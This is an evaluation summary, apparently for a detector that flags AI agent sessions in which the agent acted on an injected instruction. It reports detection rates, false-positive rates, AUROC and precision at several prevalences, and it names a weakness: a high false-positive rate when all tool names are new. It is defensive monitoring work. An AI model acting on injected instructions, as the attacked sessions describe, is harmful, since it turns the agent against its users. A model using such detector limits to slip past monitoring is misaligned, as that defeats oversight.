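| Training data | 8,775 synthetic sessions from AgentDrift |
| Unit | One finished session |
| Malicious case | The agent acted on an injection at least once |
| Threshold | Fixed in advance at the score that flags 80% of training attacks |
| Flags on attacked sessions | 641 of 831: 77.1% (74.2% to 79.9%) |
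| Flags on ordinary benign sessions | 71 of 600: 11.8% (9.5% to 14.7%) |
| Flags on hard negatives | 87 of 225: 38.7% (32.5% to 45.2%) |
| Flags on failed attacks, counted separately | 49 of 225: 21.8% (16.9% to 27.6%) |
| AUROC | 0.879 |
| Known weakness | FPR of 65.7% when all tool names are new |

The precision figures depend on the share of benign sessions that are hard negatives. The first two columns of results below assume 5%, which gives an FPR of 13.2%. The last column uses the test set's share, 27%.

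| Prevalence | Alerts per 1,000 sessions | Precision with 5% hard negatives | Precision with 27% hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196, of which 77 real | 39% (35% to 44%) | 31% |
| 1% | 138, of which 8 real | 5.6% (4.7% to 6.7%) | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 132, of which about 1 real | 0.6% (0.5% to 0.7%) | 0.4% |

A company with a different mix of benign sessions can calculate its own false positive rate from the counts. If a tenth of its benign sessions are hard negatives, the rate is about 14.5%, which lowers precision at 1% prevalence to 5.1%.
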